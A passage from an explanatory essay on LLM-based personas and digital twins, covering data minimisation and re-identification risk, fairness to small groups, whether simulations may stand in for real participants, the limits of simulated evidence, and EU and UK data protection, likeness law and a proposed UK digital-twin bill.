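On the survey, a fifth of the interview preserved about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over a demographic prompt (6.7 of 9.0 points), and the summary preserved about nine tenths. This is probably because life stories are repetitive. A person's politics may show in remarks about the police, vaccines and race, so deleting one passage leaves others that reveal the same views. Park and colleagues suggest that once a model has information relevant to the question, further details change its predictions little.

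Personal data can be reduced only so far, because the short paragraph predicted survey answers no better than demographics did. The form of the material matters too. The team condensed each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a conventional statistical model on these embeddings. The model matched only 61.6% of answers, about the same as with five demographic attributes.

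These results are a good reason to try shorter interviews, because information that people never give can't leak. A shorter interview would probably also reveal less about their relatives. But the team deleted parts of two-hour conversations rather than conducting short interviews, so the remaining fifth still covered many topics. A 24-minute interview that followed the original script in order would end at the questions about the neighbourhood, before any about politics or health, so a shorter script would need a few questions from each subject.

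The results also suggest that a builder could keep the summary and delete the recording and transcript. This would prevent a leak of the participant's exact words, but nobody could later check the summary against the original interview. Participants could check their summaries before the builder deletes the recording and transcript.

The team calls these tests exploratory, and its methods section describes such tests on a random subset of 100 participants. The figures are averages, which can hide a large loss for a small group. If a group making up 5% of the sample lost 12 points of accuracy and everyone else lost 1.8, the average loss would be 2.3 points, the same as in the test with a fifth of the interview.

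### Why a shorter record can still identify someone

Park and colleagues measured how accurate the twins were with less material, but did not measure whether an attacker could still identify the participants. Random deletion is a weak defence. If a transcript contains ten separate passages that could each identify the person, removing 80% of the text at random leaves at least one of them about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

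A summary may be no safer than the participant's own account, because it is designed to keep facts. Dropping the participants' own wording lowered survey accuracy by only 0.7 points, so most of the useful information seems to be in the facts, which an attacker can also search for. "Born in Korea, runs a cattle ranch in Montana" identifies the rancher as well as her own account would. A rewriting method such as AURA, which looks for identifying details first, deals with this risk more directly.

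### Choosing only the attributes that matter

Another way to use less data is to give the model only the attributes that help to predict the answer to a particular question. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, reduced performance by up to 30 percentage points. They also cite Hwang and colleagues (2023), who found that a person's three most relevant past opinions worked about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together. In such cases, leaving details out improves privacy with little or no loss of accuracy.

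Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing five attributes for a persona, using four German and US surveys and six open-weight models. They held out 20 questions from each survey, ten with widely varied answers and ten with little variation. Statistical methods, such as picking the five survey answers most strongly correlated with the target answer, worked better than asking a language model to choose. The models' choices were also unstable, and even the largest model made its most frequent choice in only 58% of repeated runs. Personas were most accurate on the questions with widely varied answers.

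Five answers with five options each allow 3,125 patterns, so an average pattern would fit about 80,000 US adults. Someone who saw only a prompt containing those five answers could rarely tell whose they were. But this privacy gain depends on using the persona for a narrow purpose, because each new question may need a different five attributes. A persona that answers 20 questions could require up to 100. The statistical methods also need many people's full answers to find the useful attributes, although an existing survey can supply those answers.

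Small groups may be represented less well because the majority largely determines which attributes look useful. Suppose that having faced discrimination at work correlates at 0.6 with the target answer in a group that makes up 5% of the sample, and not at all elsewhere. If the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole sample is only 0.03, and the method would not select the attribute. Fröhling and colleagues compared answers for whole populations, so their test would not detect this. Choosing attributes separately for each group would help, but only if the sample included enough members of each.

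### Using data collected for other purposes

Some persona builders have no interviews or survey answers from the people they want to represent. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether other data could replace these. They used a language model to write a persona from each person's anonymized film reviews, shopping history or answers to a different survey, and to guess that person's demographic attributes. To simulate a group such as women or Democrats, they took the 30 personas the model had most confidently placed in that group and averaged the probabilities those personas gave for each possible answer.

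They measured the error for each group as half the sum of the differences between the real and simulated shares:

error = ½ × Σ |real share − simulated share|

If 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no, but the simulation gives 50% for each, the error is 0.10. These are the average errors when the target was the General Social Survey:

| Source of the personas | Average error |
|---|---|
| A single attribute, such as "You are Male" | 0.151 |
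| A different opinion survey, with people's true demographics used to group them | 0.154 |
| The model's general knowledge | 0.160 |
| Shopping histories | 0.163 |
| The same opinion survey, with guessed demographics | 0.167 |
| Film reviews | 0.169 |

On this survey, personas built from personal records from elsewhere did no better than a prompt with one attribute. Answers to the survey itself were more useful. Personas built from 80% of its questions and people's true demographics had lower errors on the remaining questions than the one-attribute prompt in all three random splits (0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169). The advantage was largest for small groups. The personas needed at least 40% of the questions to do better consistently, so using less data reduced accuracy more clearly here than in the Stanford interview test.

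Lee and colleagues attribute much of the error to personas being assigned to the wrong group. When the model guessed people's attributes from their General Social Survey answers, even its high-confidence guesses were right about 81% of the time. Errors at this rate can badly distort the simulation of a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people belong to a group, and a model classifies 81% of members and 81% of everyone else correctly. It will place about 221 people in the group, about 41 of whom will actually be members.

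Withholding people's race or sex to protect their privacy can make a simulation less fair, because the builder has to guess them. The builder can limit this problem by keeping the true demographics separate and using them only to assign personas to groups, which consistently reduced the error. Using them to write the personas as well helped only sometimes, and it could make the descriptions focus on superficial attributes.

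Lee and colleagues warn that simulated answers can look plausible while differing substantially from a subgroup's real opinions. This can happen even when the overall total is correct. In a hypothetical town, 50% of 900 majority residents and 80% of 100 minority residents support a proposal. A simulation that puts support at 54% in the majority and 44% in the minority gets the total right, at 53%, but understates minority support by 36 points. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing group sizes and the accuracy of the demographic assignment with any simulated result. They didn't publish the personas linked to individual records, because doing so could make re-identification easier.

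### Personas from published findings

A builder can avoid interviews entirely by using published research. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, had GPT-5.2 extract traits, outcomes and the links between them from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 social science studies. To simulate people's belief in false headlines, for example, their software follows four steps:

1. It finds the 20 most relevant studies and combines their findings into a map of how demographics relate to psychological traits, and how those traits relate to belief in false headlines.
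2. It selects the best-connected traits, typically three. One might be cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an intuitive answer.
3. It takes a combination of demographic attributes from one person's census or survey record.
4. It draws a level of each trait at random, in line with those demographics and with the links between traits.

For the last step, the software draws correlated numbers *u* from a bell curve, converts each into a percentile Φ(*u*) and looks up the trait level at that percentile:

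*z* = *F*⁻¹(Φ(*u*))

A draw of 1 puts the persona at the 84th percentile. If a second trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, its draws for that persona will centre on 0.5, the 69th percentile. The personas therefore vary, and related traits tend to go together.

The privacy gain is considerable because no persona contains anyone's life story. The trait levels are invented, though the demographic combination still comes from a real person's record. The method costs less than 50 cents per task, but it can't produce a twin of a specific person. In tests with three models, it did well on belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools. Results on income redistribution were mixed, and simpler methods sometimes did better.

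The published evidence also has gaps. Most abstracts report only the direction of a relationship, so the language model supplied its strength, along with any assumptions about groups built into the model. Even a relationship that is correct on average may not apply to a group that few of the studies included.

### Large synthetic populations

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records with 1,290 possible attributes, on subjects such as education, values, skills and hobbies. Most of the records are synthetic, and software draws each of their attributes according to rules about how attributes depend on one another. For example, a persona's main language and region affect its likely level of English, and one rule excludes personas that have English as their main language but know no English.

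A fully synthetic record has no source person to identify, and users can generate as many members of a small group as they like. But records for a thousand simulated Korean-born ranchers would only reflect the assumptions in the software.

The published selection of about a million records offers much less privacy, because 599,847 of them describe real people. These people's records come from Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews, existing surveys and profiles, and a questionnaire for consenting volunteers. The team removed direct identifiers such as names and contact details but kept the attributes and written descriptions. Like a full set of questionnaire answers, a detailed record could easily be unique. Someone may be able to trace a record drawn from a Wikipedia biography back to that page.

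These records can leave attributes blank, so volunteers could decline sensitive questions. That protects them only if the model doesn't fill the gaps with guesses based on similar people. Such guesses would also bring back the stereotype.

Li and colleagues tested whether the personas followed their profiles. In 366 of 400 trials, the personas showed the assigned behaviour or correctly withheld it. This consistency doesn't show that they behave like real people with the same profile, which is also true of the personas built from chatbot logs.

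### Combining several people

A composite persona draws on several people, so no single transcript determines its answers. This protects the contributors only if the builder leaves out details unique to any one of them. Mentioning the cattle ranch would still identify the rancher, even if every other detail came from four other women.

The method of combining answers also affects fairness. Averaging the answers of five unrelated people reduces the spread to about 0.45 (1/√5) of the spread among individuals, which is a greater loss than the 0.70 Park and colleagues measured with demographic prompts. Taking each answer from one of the five contributors at random preserves the spread but breaks the links between answers, so a persona might be retired in one answer and describe a current boss in another. Any two answers come from the same person only one time in five, so a correlation of 0.5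 among people falls to 0.1 among composites.

Composites are hardest to build for the groups that most need protection. With an average of 1.3 Asian participants per combination of sex, region and age, a builder would have to combine people of different ages or regions to find five contributors. The composite would then not show how Asian participants differ by age or region.

Recruiting more Asian participants would help with both privacy and fairness. With 530 instead of 53, there would be about 13 per combination. The data would include more people, but each would be harder to single out, and researchers could check how accurate the personas are for the group. At the $90 per person that Stanford paid for both phases, the 477 additional participants would have cost about $43,000, plus bonuses and recruitment fees.

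## When a simulation stands in for the people themselves

A persona could match every answer given by the person it is based on and still have no right to speak for them. To "represent" someone can mean to resemble them, as a portrait does, or to act on their behalf, as a union official does for the members. The official may misjudge what the members want, but she can still negotiate for them because they elected her, and they can vote her out. A stranger who guessed their wishes perfectly could not sign a pay deal for them, because the stranger lacks standing, a recognised right to speak or decide for somebody else.

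People can choose someone to represent them, and the law sometimes gives someone that role, as when parents decide for a young child. A high score on an accuracy test does not give a simulation the standing to represent anyone.

### Whose account should guide Diego's care

Diego, the patient with depression and anxiety whom Bonagiri and colleagues invented, disagrees with his clinic's model about whether involving his family would harm him. The two accounts may not contradict each other, because "Should we involve the family?" combines several questions:

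| What the clinic wants to know | Who is better placed to answer |
|---|---|
| Would Diego take his medication more regularly if his sister reminded him? | Possibly the model, if its forecasts for him have proved reliable |
| How does he feel about his family knowing that he is ill? | Diego |
| Would better treatment be worth the loss of trust? | Diego |
| May the clinic contact his family? | Diego, except in an emergency or if he can't make the decision |

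A favourable prediction gives the therapist a reason to raise the subject again and ask what Diego fears, but the clinic still needs his permission to phone his sister.

The decision is harder when the illness distorts the patient's judgement. A severely depressed patient may refuse his family's help because he is convinced he is a burden to them. Clinicians sometimes override patients, but they need evidence that the patient can't make this decision. They get that evidence by talking to him, and his disagreement with a model doesn't provide it.

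Bonagiri and colleagues call the general problem "simulation without participation". The clinic tries out treatments on the model and then acts on Diego, who becomes "an object of prediction rather than a participant in interpretation". They want patients to be able to contest a model without having to prove technically that it is wrong. The clinic should also keep records showing whether a simulation influenced a treatment, how uncertain the simulation was and whether the patient had a chance to respond.

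### Would a perfect persona be enough?

Better models would make Diego's clinic wrong less often. Some critics think that even a perfect persona could not replace the person:

1. Taking part in a decision includes being able to refuse, change one's mind, reframe the question and hold others to account.
2. A persona can predict these acts but can't perform them for the person.
3. So replacing people with personas, however accurate, deprives them of part of what participation offers.

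Agnew, Bergman and colleagues defend a similar view in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024). They examined 16 proposals for using language models in place of human participants, three of them commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned greater diversity of data, and six mentioned protecting participants. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may fix some faults, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes. They argue that it can't remove the conflict with inclusion, because substitution takes away people's power to withhold data, opt out, express discontent and resist.

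The first premise assumes that participants have more power than many studies give them. Someone filling in a multiple-choice survey can stop, but they can't reframe the questions or hold anybody to account. Agnew and colleagues themselves complain that organisations call people participants without giving them any influence. A simulation therefore takes little influence away from people when it replaces a survey about window advertisements, but a great deal when it replaces a tenants' vote on demolishing their homes.

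The second premise needs testing for each of the four acts. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) provide some useful cases in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*. They asked 19 qualitative researchers to recreate interviews from their own projects, with GPT-4 playing the interviewee from a description the researcher wrote.

One researcher recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about a subject than he was willing to say. A language model simulating him might have supplied an answer. A perfect persona would decline whenever he would, but there is a greater difficulty when it says "yes", because predicting that someone would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation must still ask her if she is awake. If she is unconscious, doctors and relatives try to work out what she would have wanted. Predictions can therefore guide decisions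 about people who can't answer, but they don't remove the need to ask people who can.

Occupational therapists at first told another researcher that they tried not to separate people with dementia from other residents. By the fourth day, they admitted that they often had to. A perfect persona might reproduce that shift. But people also take part in discussions to learn and to persuade others. If personas deliberate in their place, people may be bound by a conclusion that nobody has persuaded them to accept.

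Human participants can challenge the assumption behind a question. A researcher who studied ride-sharing assumed that the apps gave drivers too little information, until some drivers told her they had all they needed. Researchers found that GPT-4 seldom challenged a question this way unless prompted. Better models may fix that, but whoever runs the persona still chooses the questions and can reword them until they get the answers they want. As one researcher put it, "You get to dictate who you're talking to". A human participant can also raise a subject that isn't on the agenda, and can complain publicly if the organisers ignore it.

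Agnew and colleagues point out that a language model standing in for a participant won't hold others to account by reporting unethical conduct to a regulator or a newspaper. A builder could program an AI agent to send such a report, but unlike the people it represents, the agent could not strike, sue or vote. Those people, however, may never learn that there is anything to complain about.

The argument is strongest on consent and accountability. It shows that people lose something when a simulation replaces them, but the loss is wrong only if they had a claim to take part. Diego has such a claim because it is his treatment and his family. Tenants have one when a council plans to demolish their homes, but homeowners have no general right to help choose a manufacturer's advertisements.

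People may also want to have a simulation take part in their place. Agnew and colleagues allow for this, but say that the organisers should ask them. If a busy tenant sent her simulated twin to a consultation, knowing its faults and able to withdraw it, she would give it an authority to represent her that it could not get from accuracy alone.

### What a simulated answer means

Researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. Agnew and colleagues' second objection is that researchers' ability to do this with a language model is very limited. Suppose instead that an alien appears in a laboratory and nudges the computer mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference for a website. The researcher can't count this as a preference, because she has no idea whether the alien has any.

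This is a good reason not to treat the model as a respondent with views of its own. It is a weaker objection to using a digital twin, because the researcher can read the twin's answer of 2 as a forecast of what a particular person would say, and she can imagine being that person. She would still need to check the forecast against people's answers.

### Objections from interviewers

Many of the researchers in the study by Kapania and colleagues were surprised by how closely the simulated answers matched real interviews, for example on how little control care home residents have over their daily routine. The researchers' doubts grew as the conversations went on. One noticed that a simulated worker mixed employees' complaints with benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience.

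Several researchers feared that simulations would harm their relationships with the people they study. One who works with Deaf people expected them to erode trust in a community already wary of misrepresentation. Participants often come to an interview because they want somebody to listen, or, as one researcher put it, "I wanna be heard." An accurate simulation can provide the same information, but it doesn't give participants the chance to tell someone themselves.

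The study is limited as evidence of what affected communities think. All 19 interviewees were researchers in the United States, most of them academics, with a professional interest in interviews continuing to be used. Some belonged to the communities they study, but much of their testimony is second-hand, so they too are speaking for others. They also used an older model with no real transcripts in its prompt, which weakens their complaints about shallow answers but not those about trust or consent.

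### The case for simulating people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Position*, arguing that human studies have faults too. People who volunteer differ from those who don't, and participants give answers that make them look good. Students and researchers in poorer countries often can't afford large samples, whereas simulating a typical experiment cost tens of dollars in 2024. Some human studies are impossible, such as testing a national policy before it is introduced.

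Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies, which look for problems before the main study, and for exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. Their best evidence is a test on 70 US survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated at 0.91 with the real effects after adjustment for sampling error, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions.

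Anthis and colleagues respond to the objections from Agnew and colleagues that would apply even to accurate simulations. They argue that these objections are aimed at "entirely turning to technological solutions", which they have not seen anyone propose, and they quote other researchers who neither expect nor want AI to replace human subjects completely. The reply is fair if it concerns research as a whole, but simulations can still replace people completely in a particular study or decision. In 2023 the start-up Synthetic Users advertised user research "without the users", and Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually carry out whole studies when human research is possible but impractical. They also accept that participants could lose income and that better simulations could help people spread political messages that seem to come from real voters.

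Sparing people from harm is a stronger reason to simulate than saving money. One proposal reviewed by Agnew and colleagues was to simulate experiments on what to say to a suicidal person. It would be unethical to test messages on suicidal people that might make things worse. Interviews about abuse or persecution can also make people relive it. One researcher in the study by Kapania and colleagues would not feel safe meeting hate groups, but thought that simulated interviews with them could help people defend themselves against such groups online. She doubted that a model could simulate refugees well. Another researcher thought that people in her field should prepare for painful subjects by working with members of the community rather than with simulations.

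Piloting interviews is the least contentious use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, had 21 qualitative researchers practise on simulated participants before interviewing real ones. The tool built each simulated participant from published research. The researchers could inspect the sources, and they made all changes to the interview script themselves. The rehearsals helped them notice hidden assumptions, reconsider whom to recruit and write better follow-up questions.

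Cooperative simulated participants gave good answers to weak questions, which hid the questions' flaws. Some researchers also ignored unexpected details because a machine had produced them, although a similar remark from a person might have been the most interesting part of the interview. The researchers' sense that the interview script had improved only partly matched the changes they had made to it.

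### What simulated answers can establish

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out when simulated answers count as evidence about people. Many researchers show that a model matches human answers in one setting and then trust it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They consider it useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, because the model's errors may differ between the settings or be related to what the researcher is studying.

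Even simulated personas that are right 90% of the time can show a false 20-point difference between men and women, if their errors all run in one direction for men and the opposite direction for women. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know how the errors are distributed, and would then have little need for the simulation.

Statistical calibration deals with the problem by also asking some real people. In one version, the estimate of an average is

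estimate = people's average + λ × (average of all the other simulated answers − average of these people's simulated answers)

The number λ controls how much the simulations influence the estimate. For example, 60% of 200 patients might accept family involvement, while simulations of the same patients give 70% and simulations of 5,000 others from the same population give 74%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (74 − 70) = 64%, and with λ = 0 it stays at 60% because the simulations have no influence. Researchers choose the λ that gives the most precise estimate. If the patients are a fair sample and the model wasn't trained on their answers, the model's errors don't bias the estimate in large samples.

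So far the gains from calibration are small. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. In another, based on 100 people's survey answers, the gain was no more than 14%. Calibration therefore depends on human participants and currently replaces few of them.

Even pilot studies run on simulated people can mislead. Hullman and colleagues describe a test on 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 are right. At those rates, a simulated pilot would support about 8 of the right ideas and 75 of the wrong ones. Only about 10% of the supported ideas would be right, no better than choosing at random. Both rates are the highest among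 the models tested, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects, but a simulated pilot can clearly support far too many wrong ideas.

The most appealing uses of simulated personas are also the hardest to check. If an experiment would be too harmful to run on people, or researchers can't reach the group they want to study, there are no human results to correct the simulation against. In the test on published studies, the share of effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the subject was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. An interviewer can use a persona to identify a question that a refugee might fear, and ask it carefully, but can't use it to establish how many refugees fear that question.

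### Why ethics review may not apply

The Stanford team spent months agreeing on its procedures with an ethics committee, but Diego's clinic might not need a committee's approval. Agnew and colleagues note that US regulations define research partly by whether it aims to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". If the clinic simulated 200 patients to publish a paper on family involvement, a committee would probably have to consider the project. If it simulated Diego to plan his treatment, the work would count as care, although the model and the risk to him could be the same.

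In other examples from Bonagiri and colleagues, an employer may simulate which staff will burn out, a platform may simulate how users will react to a new design, and a government may simulate whether the public will obey a rule. Each can describe the work as management, product development or administration. The federal rules also apply mainly to research that the US government conducts or funds, so a company using its own money often doesn't have to follow them.

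Even when ethics review applies, committees concentrate on risks to the people in the study, and under US rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. A committee could therefore approve a well-run study of simulated tenants without considering what happens to real tenants if the council relies on the results.

Bonagiri and colleagues want independent review of simulations that inform high-stakes decisions, including those about treatment, jobs, education, policing, migration and public services. Review would be proportionate to the risk, so a shop should not need a committee's permission to test a slogan on personas. Reviewers would examine consent, the evidence for the model, its effects on different groups and the means of redress.

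A committee can protect people without giving them any say, so Bonagiri and colleagues also want reviewers to examine how the people concerned take part. An employer that simulated its staff's reactions to compulsory night shifts would then have to explain how it planned to ask the staff themselves.

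## What the law protects: data, likeness or a model of the person

The warehouse worker whose remarks about lifts and ladders hinted at a seizure could want the law to protect three things. The first is her recorded data, which is her interview transcript and questionnaire answers. The second is her likeness, which is the features others recognise her by, such as her face and voice. The third is a working model of her, which is a system that answers new questions as she would.

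A person who controls the use of her data, her likeness or a model of her doesn't necessarily control the other two. For example, a company can put her photograph on a poster without using her interview transcript, or build a text persona from the transcript alone. Of the three areas of law, data protection is the most developed, while attempts to regulate models of people have barely begun.

### When a transcript is personal data

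The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, and the UK kept a closely related version after leaving the EU. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. A transcript stored under a code is still personal data for an organisation that holds the list linking codes to names.

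The transcript's legal status is less clear when the recipient doesn't have the list. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the board could link to the people who wrote them.

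The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded comments are not always personal data for everyone. They might not be for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the writers. But the board could identify the writers, so it should have told them when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive the comments.

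A life-story interview consists largely of the speaker's opinions and experiences, so after this ruling disputes will usually be about whether the speaker can be identified. AI agents have identified some interviewees for less than 50 cents each, and it is hard to argue that such a cheap method is unlikely to be used. A transcript that was anonymous in a company's hands in 2024 could therefore become personal data there later, even if its text stays the same.

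In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Millendorf, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner. In essence, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if another organisation could. The definition determines when the GDPR applies at all, according to an analysis published by the IAPP. A company with coded transcripts would therefore have had a stronger argument that it could ignore the whole regulation.

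National governments rejected the change. The IAPP reported that a draft dated 20 February 2026 had already dropped it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing definition applies until they agree on another. The Council also wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to Rudl's German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

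The GDPR covers organisations based in the EU, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It generally doesn't cover a US university that interviews US adults, as Stanford did. A research group based in the EU that obtained the same people's answers in identifiable form would have to comply when it used them.

### Sensitive answers and sensitive guesses

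Organisations may not use special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation, so a two-hour interview about someone's life will usually cover several. Answers to a depression scale are health data, but an extraversion score is ordinary personal data because personality is not on the list.

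Another exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It would help someone who builds personas from broadcast interviews, but they would still need a general legal ground for using the data.

EU courts have treated inferences about a person as personal data. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script were the candidate's personal data because they expressed an opinion about the candidate. An inference can also be sensitive when the underlying fact is not. In 2022 the Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal sexual orientation, so the special rules for sensitive data applied.

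In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court held that the ban on using sensitive information applies whether or not the information is correct. If the warehouse worker's employer gets an answer from her twin indicating that she has a long-term illness, and the employer knows whose twin it is, that answer is probably health data about her even if she is well. It is less clear whether the same applies to an answer the twin could give but hasn't, because nobody has yet recorded or used it.

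This makes it awkward for people to exercise their rights over a twin. The GDPR entitles them to get a copy of their data and have errors corrected. An organisation can hand over a transcript and a log of past answers, but not every answer the twin might give in future. Bonagiri and colleagues note that correction is also difficult when the error lies in an inferred trait or a model's internal state. The person can't simply ask for a database field to be edited.

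Another rule restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that this rule applies too late. A therapist might start treating Diego as uncooperative because of his twin, long before making any formal decision. However, the Court of Justice read the rule broadly in 2023, holding that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply if an insurer relied heavily on a twin's answers.

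### New purposes and erasure

Under the principle of purpose limitation, organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. A shop that recorded purchases to run a loyalty scheme would struggle to argue that interviewing a simulation of the customer built from those records is compatible with that purpose.

The GDPR gives scientific research more freedom by treating it as compatible with the purpose for which the data were originally collected, provided researchers take precautions such as minimising the data. As part of the current reform, the presidency of the Council of the EU has proposed clarifying that researchers need no additional compatibility test. This would help a university that wants to build digital twins from an old survey.

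Much then depends on who counts as a researcher. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that someone could reasonably describe as scientific, including commercial research. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, recounts that peers raised concerns about this breadth when debating the bill in December 2024. A company testing whether twins predict survey answers could plausibly claim to be doing scientific research, but it would have a weaker claim if it sold the twins' reactions to advertisements.

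People can demand that an organisation erase their data on several grounds, for example if it no longer needs the data, or if they withdraw consent and it has no other legal ground for keeping it. An organisation that has passed the data on must also tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Researchers can refuse if erasure would make their research impossible or seriously impair it, but removing one person out of a thousand would rarely do that.

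Other people mentioned in the transcript have rights too. If an interviewee mentions her brother's arrest, anyone who knows the family could identify him, so the passage is his personal data as well as hers. But he is unlikely to hear about it, because researchers need not inform him if that would take disproportionate effort.

### Whether a trained model contains anyone's data

With a prompt-based twin, the transcript remains a separate document, so the ordinary rules apply to it. A fine-tuned twin is harder to classify because its weights are numbers that nobody can read as a record. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the relations between them. On this view, people have rights over the model's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

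The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position in December 2024. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract that data from the model or that users could obtain it through their questions. The Board said regulators should assess case by case whether a model is anonymous.

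The Board also considers that a model cannot be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. One example is a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice. An adapter trained to answer as one interviewee seems similar, at least if someone can still link it to the interviewee. A model trained on a thousand people's answers to predict national opinion is much less like that example, and could be anonymous if it doesn't repeat what they said.

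The Board says that regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or, if necessary, the model itself. The opinion guides EU regulators but doesn't bind courts. UK courts may consider it and the recent EU rulings, but they don't have to follow either.

### Faces, voices and written imitations

Likeness laws deal with recognisable imitation, whether or not the imitator holds any data. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a property right in the commercial use of their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Simulated voices count if listeners can readily attribute them to a particular person. The Act also applies to anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

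In this statute a likeness is an image, so most of the Act does not cover a text-only persona. It does cover the person's name. A company would be using an interviewee's name commercially if it advertised a chatbot under that name, but not if it called the chatbot "Participant 412".

The Danish government published a draft in 2025 that would restrict the sharing of realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics. Onwurah's briefing for the UK bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, describes the Danish rules as already enacted. According to the briefing, they give citizens "full ownership rights" over their face, voice and body, and platforms that don't remove imitations quickly may face fines. A politician's summary is weak authority on another country's law, and "ownership" goes further than the draft, which gave people a right to object to imitations. Neither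 description covers a written imitation of someone's opinions.

The UK has no general right to one's likeness, but other rules have been applied to written imitation. In 1998 Alan Clark, a politician known for his published diaries, won a case against the *Evening Standard* over a spoof diary that carried his name and picture. He won because the judge found that a substantial number of readers would think he had written it, not because the paper had imitated his way of thinking. A clearly labelled persona would not mislead readers in this way, nor would an anonymous one, because its words would not be attributed to a named person.

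Property rights also carry a risk for the people they are meant to help. According to Onwurah's briefing, people can license or transfer their Tennessee rights, so someone short of money might permanently sell control of their voice. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time.

### The UK bill on digital twins

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, introduced a bill about the model itself on 9 September 2026. In a press release, Onwurah (2026), *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, she calls the practice she wants to ban "stealth-twinning". Her briefing gives a provisional definition of a digital twin with three parts:

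1. It is a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual.
2. Its maker created it to simulate human appearance, "cognitive performance" or both.
3. It has characteristics such as speech, knowledge, behaviour, personality, values or preferences.

A text persona built from an interview meets all three conditions without a face, voice or name. The main advance on the likeness laws is that someone's values and personality count even if nobody could recognise the person from a picture.

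The much wider definition described in the press release would cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. That could include a film service that has inferred that a customer likes westerns. Under the three-part definition, the company could argue that its service predicts what she will watch but doesn't simulate how she thinks. Bonagiri and colleagues draw a similar line between recommending items and making claims about a person's mind. The narrower definition is better for consent, because people who had to approve every personalised service would soon stop reading the requests.

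The bill would require the person's explicit consent, in the sense the UK GDPR uses for special-category data. At present, a company can often model someone from ordinary personal data without consent if it can show that its legitimate interests outweigh the person's. The bill would remove that option for digital twins, whether or not the data was sensitive.

Children under 13 could not give consent. UK data protection law already uses this age for online services, but lets a parent consent for a younger child. The briefing leaves open whether a parent could also approve a twin. The argument for a complete ban would be that the child has to live with the model afterwards. Onwurah is concerned about data from smart toys and cameras in cots.

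The planned exemptions cover "educational research purposes" and people who have died. A university would probably rely on the research exemption, but whether it covered a project that supplies its twins to companies would depend heavily on the details. The exemption for the dead follows the GDPR, which doesn't protect them either. A widow would have no say if a company simulated her husband from his old messages, unless her own data was involved.

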